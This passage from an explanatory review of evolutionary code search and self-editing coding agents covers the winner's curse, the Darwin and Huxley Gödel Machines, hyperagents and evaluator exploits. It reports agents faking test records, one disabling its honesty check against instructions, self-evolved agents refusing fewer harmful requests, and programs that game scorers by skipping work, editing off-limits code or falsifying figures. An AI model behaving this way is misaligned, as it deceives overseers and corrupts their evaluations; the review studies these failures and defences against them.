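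The evidence for evolution is mixed so far. Building on earlier programs clearly helps on some problems, but at budgets of tens of dollars nobody has shown that the more complicated ways of choosing parents are reliably worth using. Larger budgets might favour them, though Gideoni and colleagues cite one comparison, at hundreds of dollars per experiment, in which a very simple system was still competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open mathematical statements.

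### The winner's curse

A search that tests many candidates and keeps the best tends to overestimate how good the winner is, because the winning score usually owes something to luck. This bias is called the winner's curse. Suppose a search produces 100 candidates, each with a true accuracy of 50 percent, and tests each on 30 questions. A candidate gets 15 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. The highest scorer of the 100 gets nearly 22 right on average, or about 73 percent, but its expected accuracy on new questions is still 50 percent.

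The size of the error depends on how many candidates there are and how well the search tests them. This table gives the winner's expected score when every candidate's true accuracy is 50 percent.

| Candidates | 30 questions each | 300 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 54% |
| 100 | 73% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 59% |

A longer search makes the problem worse, but using ten times as many questions reduces the error by about two-thirds. Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average, but its score still overstates how good it is.

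Gideoni and colleagues saw this with agent scaffolds, programs that decide how to call a language model several times to answer one question. They evolved scaffolds for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with three search methods, including ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling. Each search tested its candidates three times on each of the 30 problems from 2024. On the 2025 problems, the accuracy of the best scaffolds from each search fell by more than 10 percent. The 2025 problems may have been harder, but a hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer lost only about 5 percent and beat all the evolved ones.

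They then tested the winners ten times on the original 2024 problems. The scores were lower than the searches had reported, and the drop wasn't due to harder questions. The difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling also disappeared. In a random pair of runs, one from each method, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49 percent chance of being better.

The winner's curse doesn't affect a mathematical record in the same way. If a program finds a valid packing with a total of 2.636, that score is accurate however lucky the search was. But luck still matters when someone uses the record to argue that one search method is better than another, since another run of the same method might not find it.

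### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of the methods should use the same language model, evaluator and problem description, but prompts are harder to equalise. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as putting circles in the corners. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The simpler methods did worse with the hints than without them, probably because the hints had been written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave every method a plain prompt in their main comparison.

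Each method should also get the same budget in tokens or money, counting failed calls and repeated attempts. Each should run with several seeds, and the results should show the whole range of scores, including the best. One simple measure is how often a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. At least one competitor should be plain sampling. Evaluators should rerun each method's winning programs outside the search to check that they do the whole task.

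When scores are noisy, Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 test questions for a final result, counting repeats. During the search, they suggest testing every candidate briefly and then retesting the top 20 percent more thoroughly, which costs about half as much as testing every candidate thoroughly. With this two-stage testing and a better way of comparing candidates, even independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer.

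The final score should come from a held-out test. For example, in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) used ShinkaEvolve to find faster programs for fitting a line or a more complicated formula to data. In their artificial tasks, the search used 20 datasets and the final timing used 10 others. They ran each program several times and took the median time, so that one lucky run couldn't decide the winner. On a large physics dataset, the new program was twice as fast as carefully optimised standard ones. A search cost about $10 and pays for itself after about 500 to 70,000 uses of the new program, depending on the task.

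Outsiders couldn't compare AlphaEvolve with plain sampling in 2025 because Google kept the system private. Google Cloud customers can now run that comparison with their own evaluators, but the customer results that Google published in May 2026 compare AlphaEvolve only with the companies' earlier solutions.

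## What happens when agents rewrite their own code?

A coding agent is a program, so a search that improves programs can also work on the agent that writes the edits. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which includes the model's instructions and tools. An agent that becomes a better programmer by editing its own scaffold may make better edits next time.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to an agent's scaffold from changes to the model's parameters. Editing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo, but training the model produces more stable gains. Most of the systems below change only the scaffold.

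The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. A program without such a user needs its own way to distinguish good changes from bad ones.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed mathematical proof as the test for accepting a rewrite. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms are formal statements that describe the machine's hardware, its program, what is known about its environment, and its utility. Utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

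The searcher tries possible rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the searcher itself.

Leaving the program as it is includes the option of searching further. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 105, but further search can be expected to lead to 108. The machine then keeps searching instead of switching. A rewrite that passes this test is therefore the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

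The drawback is that a Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber wasn't worried by this, because he thought people couldn't do much without a proof either. But engineers regularly improve programs by trying things out. Nobody can prove from axioms that a new search tool will help a language model fix bugs, since that depends on how the model behaves. Later systems therefore test each change on sample tasks. A test is much easier than a proof, but its result may be due to luck, and it covers only the tasks in the sample.

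### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of testing with an archive like those in quality diversity. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), starts with one simple coding agent that has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

1. **Parent choice.** The program picks an agent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, so it may pick one that scores 30 percent and has no children ahead of one that scores 40 percent and has many. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
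2. **Diagnosis.** A language model reads the records of the parent's attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature, such as a better editing tool.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
4. **Scoring.** The child tries 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents then try another 140.
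5. **Return to the archive.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The language model's parameters never change, and neither do the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training programs and produce new models, but they left this to future work because of the computation required.

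The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) ran for 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the starting agent, and 30.7 percent of the Polyglot tasks, up from 14.2 percent. Useful changes included viewing a file by line numbers, replacing an exact piece of text instead of a whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

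The Polyglot result also shows the winner's curse. The winning agent had scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search. The starting agent scored about 14 percent on both those tasks and the full benchmark, so the full benchmark wasn't noticeably harder. About 7 of the 24 points gained in the search were therefore probably luck or overfitting.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues call its language model costs significant. A full run of Gödel Agent, an earlier self-editing system, cost about $15, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

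Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed. When the original agent made all the edits, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. Without an archive, each new agent had to build on the last, and a single bad edit made later progress harder. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

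### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that agents that score well on coding tasks often don't produce good children, contrary to the assumption behind the DGM. Their system, the HGM, scores an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants and taking the fraction passed.

In this invented family tree, the original agent has two children, A and B, each with two children of its own, and every agent has taken 20 tests.

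| Agent | Tests passed | Own score | Family's tests passed | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 20 | 40% | 69 of 140 | 49% |
| A | 14 of 20 | 70% | 27 of 60 | 45% |
| A's first child | 7 of 20 | 35% | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| A's second child | 6 of 20 | 30% | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| B | 12 of 20 | 60% | 34 of 60 | 57% |
| B's first child | 11 of 20 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| B's second child | 11 of 20 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |

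A is the best programmer, but its edits produce children that perform poorly. The DGM would choose A more often than B, because A scores higher and both have two children. The HGM favours B, which has the best family score in the tree.

For each agent, the HGM draws a random success rate from those that fit the family's results. It picks the agent with the highest draw, which isn't always the one with the highest family score. B's children have taken only 20 tests each, so their draws vary more than B's and they can still be picked. The program also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing.

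Wang and colleagues checked how well each measure predicted an agent's long-term value as a parent. Family scores had a correlation of 0.78 with that value on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with only 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures used by the DGM and another earlier system. The HGM's best agent solved 56.7 percent of the SWE-bench tasks used in the search, which took less than half as much processor time as the DGM's. With a stronger model, GPT-5, an agent from the HGM solved 57.0 percent of SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of tasks, and matched the best officially checked agent designed by people.

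The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) paper proves that a system that knew every agent's true long-term value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources. The HGM only estimates long-term value, by averaging over an agent and its descendants, although the true value depends on the best of them. The theorem therefore gives a reason to look at descendants, but it does not guarantee that a particular edit will help.

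### Editing the improvement procedure

In the DGM, people wrote the step that diagnoses the parent agent and proposes a feature specifically for coding. The design also relies on agents getting better at changing their own code as they get better at coding, which wouldn't happen with a skill like writing poetry.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first published in March 2026) combines a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent proposes and makes changes to the program, including to itself. People still set the language model, the evaluator and, in the main experiments, how parent agents are chosen.

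They tested this on two tasks: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot to move. During the search, the robot had to walk. In the final test, it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
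|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper decisions make the improvement look larger than it is. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't answer in the required format, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM is also not statistically significant, but they did at least as well without anyone adapting them to the tasks. On Polyglot they reached 26.7 percent, somewhat below the original DGM.

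To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, Zhang and colleagues gave hyperagents from these runs the new task of marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and let it make 50 new versions of the task agent.

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in marking accuracy after 50 versions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
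| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing in a similar test. During the earlier runs, the hyperagents had written code to track scores across versions and store notes, which is useful for almost any task. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should be to combine their strengths.

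Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, used a similar pair of agents to design optimisation programs that learn. Starting from a naive design, the search found programs that beat recent human-designed ones on three kinds of problem.

### Learning from the whole population

Self-editing systems usually diagnose an agent from its own records or those of a few others, although the archive holds many more. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined how much information this leaves unused. In one run of an earlier method, Group-Evolving Agents (GEA), the best agent failed 9 of the 60 tasks that at least one other agent had solved.

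Population-centred evolution compares all the agents' attempts at a task before it changes a parent. In one example, 6 of 17 attempts had solved the task and 10 had ended without submitting any code. Earlier edits had allowed more retries, but that hadn't reliably helped. The comparison pointed to the part of the scaffold that ends an attempt, which didn't check whether the agent had produced anything. The child's code added that check and allowed a limited number of repairs.

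| | GEA | Population-centred evolution | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | 68.9% | 72.1% | 36% |
| Polyglot, 225 tasks | 90.8% | 96.7% | 59% |

Both methods used the same language models and starting agent. Yan and colleagues ran each method twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot, and the new method's worst run had a higher search score than GEA's best. Repeated runs are better evidence than a single comparison, though two or three are still few.

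The gap between the population and its best agent is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues see it as a sign that useful abilities are scattered among the agents, but luck would also produce a gap. If 20 identical agents each have a 10 percent chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one solves it is 88 percent. The new method narrowed the gap by 30 percent on SWE-bench and almost closed it on Polyglot, which suggests that luck doesn't explain the whole gap.

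### Improving without a score

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes benchmark scores from the search altogether. An agent reads records of earlier self-editing sessions, looks for places where the work went badly, and changes its own code to avoid the same problems. For example, if an earlier session had trouble reading a long file, the agent may write a tool that shows selected lines. The agent can check that its code runs, but it gets no test tasks.

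Each search keeps two lines of agents for ten generations. One line has a general instruction to develop missing abilities, and the other has one to respond better when something fails. Yang and colleagues tested the last agent in each line, so the winner's curse didn't affect the choice. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek V4 Flash as the language model.

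| Benchmark | GPT: start | GPT: two final agents | DeepSeek: start | DeepSeek: two final agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 77.5 and 75.0 | 81.7 | 86.7 and 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3 | 60.0 and 58.3 | 68.3 | 66.7 and 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8 | 55.1 and 44.9 | 65.2 | 73.0 and 71.9 |

The two agents' average score rose in all six cases. The searches cost $6.52 with GPT and $4.03 with DeepSeek. Searches guided by scores gave similar results but cost more, at $7.53 to $12.35 with GPT and $7.90 to $8.59 with DeepSeek. With more generous limits, one of the DeepSeek agents solved 82.0 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, matching the best of nine publicly compared scaffolds.

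The gains vary a lot, however. On Terminal-Bench, one GPT agent solved ten more tasks than the starting agent, and the other solved only one more. Without a score, the search may also drift. In the GPT run, the first few generations added general editing and viewing tools, but most later changes made records of self-editing easier to read, which helps little with other tasks.

### Do the gains compound?

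Self-improvement would compound if each improved agent made the next improvement larger or easier. There is some evidence that improved agents make better edits. Progress slowed in the DGM when the original agent made every edit, and transferred meta agents gave hyperagents a large head start. SelfSearch also scored higher on SWE-bench when the editing agent could change, by 2.9 points with DeepSeek and 1.6 with GPT, but those differences are only about two to four tasks out of 120.

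The head start didn't clearly raise the final score. After 200 steps on the marking task, hyperagents that began with earlier improvements reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. They also started one search from an existing marking program written by experts, and its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. That gain is much smaller than the gains from a starting agent that couldn't produce a valid answer.

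Many of the early gains probably come from adding basic features that a good scaffold needs. SelfSearch starts from a modified version of the DGM's original agent, and the first additions in its GPT run were exact text replacement and viewing files by line numbers, both of which the DGM had added in 2025. Once an agent has the standard tools, further improvements may be harder to find.

The language model matters more than the scaffold in some of these comparisons. DGM's original agent solved 20 percent of its SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while SelfSearch's starting agent solved 81.7 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The task selection and some of the code also differed, but most of the 62-point difference must come from the newer model. Self-editing added 30 points to DGM's score and 5 to SelfSearch's.

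The scaffold still matters with a better model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the DGM's starting agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, while the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. The same edits therefore helped several models, but by very different amounts.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to draft, improve, debug and combine machine-learning programs, then used it in an evolutionary search and measured the effects of the training and the search separately. On a benchmark of scientific problems not used in training, the system matched the best known result on 50 percent of problems with the original model and 70 percent with the trained one. In a separate comparison with the model held fixed, using the paper's search instead of another scaffold raised the share from 20 to 50 percent. The trained model had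 learned to write better edits, but people designed its training, so the system doesn't yet improve itself repeatedly.

Improvements evolved on one coding benchmark carry over to another, but not equally in both directions. The DGM agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot reached only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, up from 20.0. This is probably because SWE-bench requires an agent to navigate large projects, while most Polyglot exercises involve writing a single file. Outside coding, the original DGM failed until people adapted it. Hyperagents are the best evidence so far that a search can make this adaptation without human help.

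### Loss of safe behaviour

An agent can also get worse in ways that the benchmark doesn't measure. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some agents claimed to have run tests they hadn't run, and wrote false records of the results. The researchers then rewarded agents for not doing this. Some agents found real solutions, but one got a perfect score by disabling the check for false claims, despite an instruction to leave it alone. The researchers discovered this because the archive recorded every change to the code.

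*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied such side effects more broadly and called them misevolution. In one experiment, a coding agent learned by writing notes on strategies that worked, while its language model, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, stayed fixed. After the agent had built up notes over three rounds on SWE-bench, the researchers asked it to write harmful programs.

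| | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Wrote a working harmful program | 0.6% | 20.6% |

Nobody had tried to make the agent less safe, and the notes were about ordinary programming. The agent may have become less safe because the notes all describe ways to complete a task and never present refusing as a success. Whatever the cause, this shows that a fixed language model can behave much less safely after changes to the material around it.

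Training the model on its own tasks had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested models from Absolute Zero, the system that writes and solves its own programming puzzles, and found them less safe than the original models. When they repeated the training for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. An agent trained to use a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

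The researchers also gave agents invented records in which a particular action had often earned good feedback. For example, a customer-service agent might see that refunds please customers and start offering them to people who hadn't asked. In over 60 percent of the 40 cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback but now harmed the user or the business. They wrote the cases to bring out this problem, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in normal use.

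Agents that built their own tools created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76 percent of cases, and they failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93 percent of the time.

The benchmarks used for hyperagents, SelfSearch and population-centred evolution measure how well agents do their tasks, so they wouldn't show if agents began refusing fewer requests. Developers could run the same safety tests on every new agent before it joins the archive. But if those results also decide which agents reproduce, the search may produce agents that pass the tests without being safer, as happened when the DGM agent disabled the check on its honesty. Developers would therefore have to keep some safety tests out of the selection process.

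## How do evolved systems cheat their evaluators?

One Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score by disabling the check on its honesty. Such exploits are a familiar problem in evolutionary search, and they don't require any intention to cheat. A search keeps whatever scores well, so if skipping the work scores better than doing it, the search copies the candidates that skip it.

### How an exploit spreads

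Suppose one candidate in a population of 100 accidentally exploits a flaw in the evaluator and scores higher than any candidate that doesn't. In each generation, the search keeps the 20 best candidates and makes five altered copies of each. The alteration breaks the exploit in one copy out of five.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates with the exploit | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 80 |

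From generation 3 on, all 20 parents use the exploit, so useful work on the problem has practically stopped.

The exploit can be very rare at first. If one altered copy in 10,000 contains it, someone who reads a few dozen programs will almost certainly miss it. But a search that makes 10,000 copies has a 63 percent chance of producing it at least once, and selection can then spread it from a single copy.

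### Towers, upside-down robots and playing dead

Researchers used to share stories about exploits mainly by word of mouth. In 2018, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected many of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells three of them.

In 1994 Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that moved quickly, so he rewarded the horizontal speed of their centre of mass. The search produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. They scored well because a tall body moves a long way horizontally as it falls.

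Another example comes from the six-legged robot that learned to cope with damage. The search turned the robot upside down and so found a gait in which no foot touches the ground. This broke no rule and did no harm, but such a gait sounds impossible, and finding one shows how easily a designer can be wrong about what a task allows.

In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues were studying programs that copy themselves. To block mutations that sped up copying, they tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying still sped up over time, because the programs had evolved not to copy when they received the test environment's inputs, and to copy quickly everywhere else. This didn't require any program to understand that it was being tested, since a mutant that happened to stall on those inputs would pass the test and then outbreed its rivals.

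### *AI Finds A Way*

Lehman and Clune also worked on *AI Finds A Way*, which extends the earlier collection to all of machine learning. Its 26 accounts represent the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists themselves, and the rest come from papers, interviews and posts. Because Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

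The accounts fall into five overlapping groups. Two contain welcome surprises, such as new strategies in Go and new experiments in physics, and the other three contain mostly failures.

- **Flaws in the score.** The system earns points for something its designers didn't want.
- **Gaps in the environment.** The system pursues the right goal but uses a bug or a missing restriction.
- **Failures with language models.** The same problems recur when a language model produces the candidates, judges them or guides the learning.

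The distinction between a flawed score and a flawed environment is often unclear, but it affects how designers fix the problem. They can correct a flawed score by rewarding something else, but they need to add a restriction to close a gap in the environment.

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution to design a physical circuit that would produce a regular wave at 25,000 cycles per second. Such a circuit, called an oscillator, normally needs capacitors to keep time, but they left them out. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It had become a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The test didn't detect this because it measured each circuit for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time.

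A search can also cheat on variety. ACES, a 2024 system, used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required. The labels determined where each puzzle went in a MAP-Elites archive. In one experiment, the writing model began adding comments that described simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the labelling model repeated those descriptions. The archive filled with puzzles that only looked varied. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. Because the exploit affected the behaviour descriptor rather than the fitness score, the failure would have looked like progress in a count of filled cells.

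Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, the forerunner of AlphaEvolve, says that some of its evolved programs changed their own inputs or returned the wrong type of number to confuse the evaluator. FunSearch also found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. Novikov suspects that searches over code are especially prone to exploits because a program can act on the system that scores it.

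### A scheduler that skipped 99 of 100 transactions

Recent studies of program evolution have measured exploits more systematically. In one task used by Oved and colleagues, programs had to order database transactions to finish them all quickly. Each test had three workloads of 100 transactions. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + *T*), where *T* is the total time. A legitimate program from EvoX, one of the three evolutionary systems they compared, took 227 time units and scored 4,386.

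The best program from another system, AdaEvolve, took 46 units and scored 21,277, about four times the best earlier score. It scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. The evaluator checked the returned list for errors and repeats, but not for missing transactions.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs did this. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, so the two exploits moved AdaEvolve's average from last to first among the three systems. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions from one workload, but this was harder to spot because its score of 4,973 was only 13 percent higher than that of the best legitimate program.

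In their later study of token costs, Oved and colleagues checked for exploits in all five tasks. Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the work.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Running language models | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Transaction scheduling | Scheduling 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
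| Cloudcast (sending data) | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast (sending data) | Understating the price | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangles | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The worst scheduling run resembled the invented example above. Its 69 best programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of its candidates got the exploit's score.

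### A memory saver that saved nothing

While a language model processes a text, it stores numbers for each token in a KV cache. With long texts, the cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to write programs that decide which tokens to discard from the cache. In one test, a program had to discard 88 percent of the tokens while the model still answered questions about the text.

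The model scored 95.7 with no tokens discarded. Two evolved programs that were supposed to discard tokens scored 95.6, which was suspiciously high, and they turned out to be keeping every token. The original code sorted the tokens by importance and then kept only the top ones, but a mutation had deleted the five characters that shortened the list. The evaluator never checked the list's length. After Poudel and colleagues restored the deleted code, the same programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.6 of the best program from their other runs.

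The language model that wrote the mutation may have left out the cut by mistake. A programmer would eventually fix such a bug in ordinary code, but in this search it produced the highest score.

In a longer run, such an exploit replaced a legitimate program. After 1,073 steps, the search had found a legitimate program that scored 90.7 while discarding 83 percent of the tokens. By step 1,264, a program that didn't discard them had replaced it as the best, with a score of 95.6. This time, the mutation was in a part of the code that comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve's prompt didn't mention these markers, and its editing routine didn't enforce them.

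### Defences and what they miss

Checking the output had the clearest effect in these studies. In transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of plain sampling before Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, and 1.02 times afterwards. Such checks can take little computation. They had to rerun only about six of the 200 programs in each run, because they reran a program only if it would beat the best valid one so far.

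The difficulty is knowing what to check. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) argues that performance problems suit automated search partly because their solutions are easy to verify. Its example is checking that a load balancer schedules every task, which is indeed straightforward. But the scheduling exploit passed because a benchmark from the same research group lacked the equivalent check.

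Rerunning a program can also repeat the original error. Cloudcast's evaluator used figures supplied by the program itself to calculate the price of sending data. Some programs delivered all the data but supplied false figures, so they passed the delivery check and got the same low price on every rerun. Oved and colleagues caught them only by comparing the figures with the real network. A second evaluator therefore needs its own source of data as well as its own code.

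Cheng and colleagues recommend limiting which parts of the code a search can edit. Poudel and colleagues propose making OpenEvolve reject any edit outside the marked area, which would take about ten lines of code. This check would have stopped the exploit in their longer run but not the scheduling exploit, since the search has to be free to change the schedule. Tight limits can also rule out good solutions.

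Fresh test data prevents a program from memorising answers, but not from using a shortcut that works on any data. The scheduling evaluator already drew a random workload for each test, but a program could still save time by leaving out transactions.

A second agent can also read each program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested this on packing 26 circles into a square. The inspector was the cheaper of the study's two models, and programs it flagged couldn't become parents. The table shows the share of programs flagged and the best valid score from two runs.

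| Model writing the programs | Could it read past attempts? | Flagged | Best with inspector | Best without inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without the inspector, the stronger model produced scores above ten billion. The last column leaves out scores above 3, which are impossible because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's, and this limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88.

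Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the inspector improved the stronger model's results, but the table shows no gain once the impossible scores are removed. The inspector also used part of the budget, so the search produced fewer programs. Nobody measured how many exploits it missed or how many honest programs it rejected. False comments can also mislead a language model that reads code, as ACES showed.

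A strict evaluator seems the better first defence on this problem. Oved and colleagues' evaluator for circle packing checked the circles directly, and they found no exploits among the winners of 120 runs. But a smaller model wrote their programs, and it lacked the file access that Ishibashi and colleagues' agents had, so the evaluator may not explain the whole difference.

### Is evolution worse than reinforcement learning?

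Gradient-based reinforcement learning produces exploits too. OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could go in circles and keep hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make every creature look like a random other one. When a creature next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the evaluator counted a success. This gave the agent a recorded success rate of 40 percent, far higher than that of earlier systems.

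Dharna and colleagues conclude that exploits aren't specific to one kind of algorithm, since different methods keep finding similar ones. They compare the upside-down robot with a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with almost no foot contact. The comparison isn't clean, because the humanoid's training combined reinforcement learning with novelty search. Still, the boat and the NetHack agent show that exploits can arise without evolution. We can't tell from these stories which method cheats more often, because nobody counted the experiments without exploits.

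Evolution and reinforcement learning may behave similarly because both try many things and reinforce what scores well, so a rare exploit can come to dominate in either. How a system cheats may depend more on what it can change than on how it learns. A walking robot can exploit only its simulated body and world, while a program may be able to reach the evaluator's memory, whichever method produced it.

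The scheduling task allows a comparison with plain sampling, though not with reinforcement learning. Oved and colleagues' ratios imply that the best of 8,000 independent samples scored about 4,200, so none of them used the AdaEvolve exploit. Exploits may be easier to reach by building on earlier programs, but this is weak evidence, because the winning program used the exploit in only 3 of 120 evolutionary runs of 200 programs each. If the exploit were equally common in batches of 200 samples, 8,000 samples would still miss it more than a third of the time. The language model also matters, since the same searches with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no winning scheduler that skipped transactions.

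A direct test would leave a known flaw in the evaluator and count how often each method's best result used it.

Exploits are probably easier to remove in program evolution than after reinforcement learning. In program evolution, the language model usually stays fixed, so developers can delete the offending programs from the archive, repair the evaluator, and continue the search from the remaining programs. Reinforcement learning stores the exploit in the network's parameters, so developers may have to return to an earlier version or train the behavior away.

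### Are exploits useful?

Oved and colleagues see a benefit in finding exploits, because they reveal flaws in a test that others rely on. The worst scheduling exploit appeared in two of 40 AdaEvolve runs and exposed a flaw that could have distorted other researchers' results too. A researcher who did only one run would have had a 5 percent chance of seeing the exploit, and one who did three would have had about a 15 percent chance.

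This is a good argument for attacking an evaluator before using it. A developer can run a trial search, read the winning programs, repair the flaws and start again. It is a weaker defence of exploits in the main search, where they use up the budget and can displace real progress, as in the memory experiment. Exploits are also useful only if someone notices them. A score four times the previous record is suspicious, but OpenEvolve's 13 percent gain could easily have been mistaken for the result of a better scheduler.

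A trial without exploits doesn't prove that the evaluator is sound. Even after 120 clean runs, the true rate of exploits could plausibly be as high as one run in 40. A stronger system may also find exploits that weaker ones missed. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same NetHack task without discovering the hallucination trick, and only the stronger of Ishibashi and colleagues' two models produced exploits. Developers therefore need to retest an evaluator whenever they change the model that writes the candidates.

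## How can a system be tested when nobody specified its abilities?

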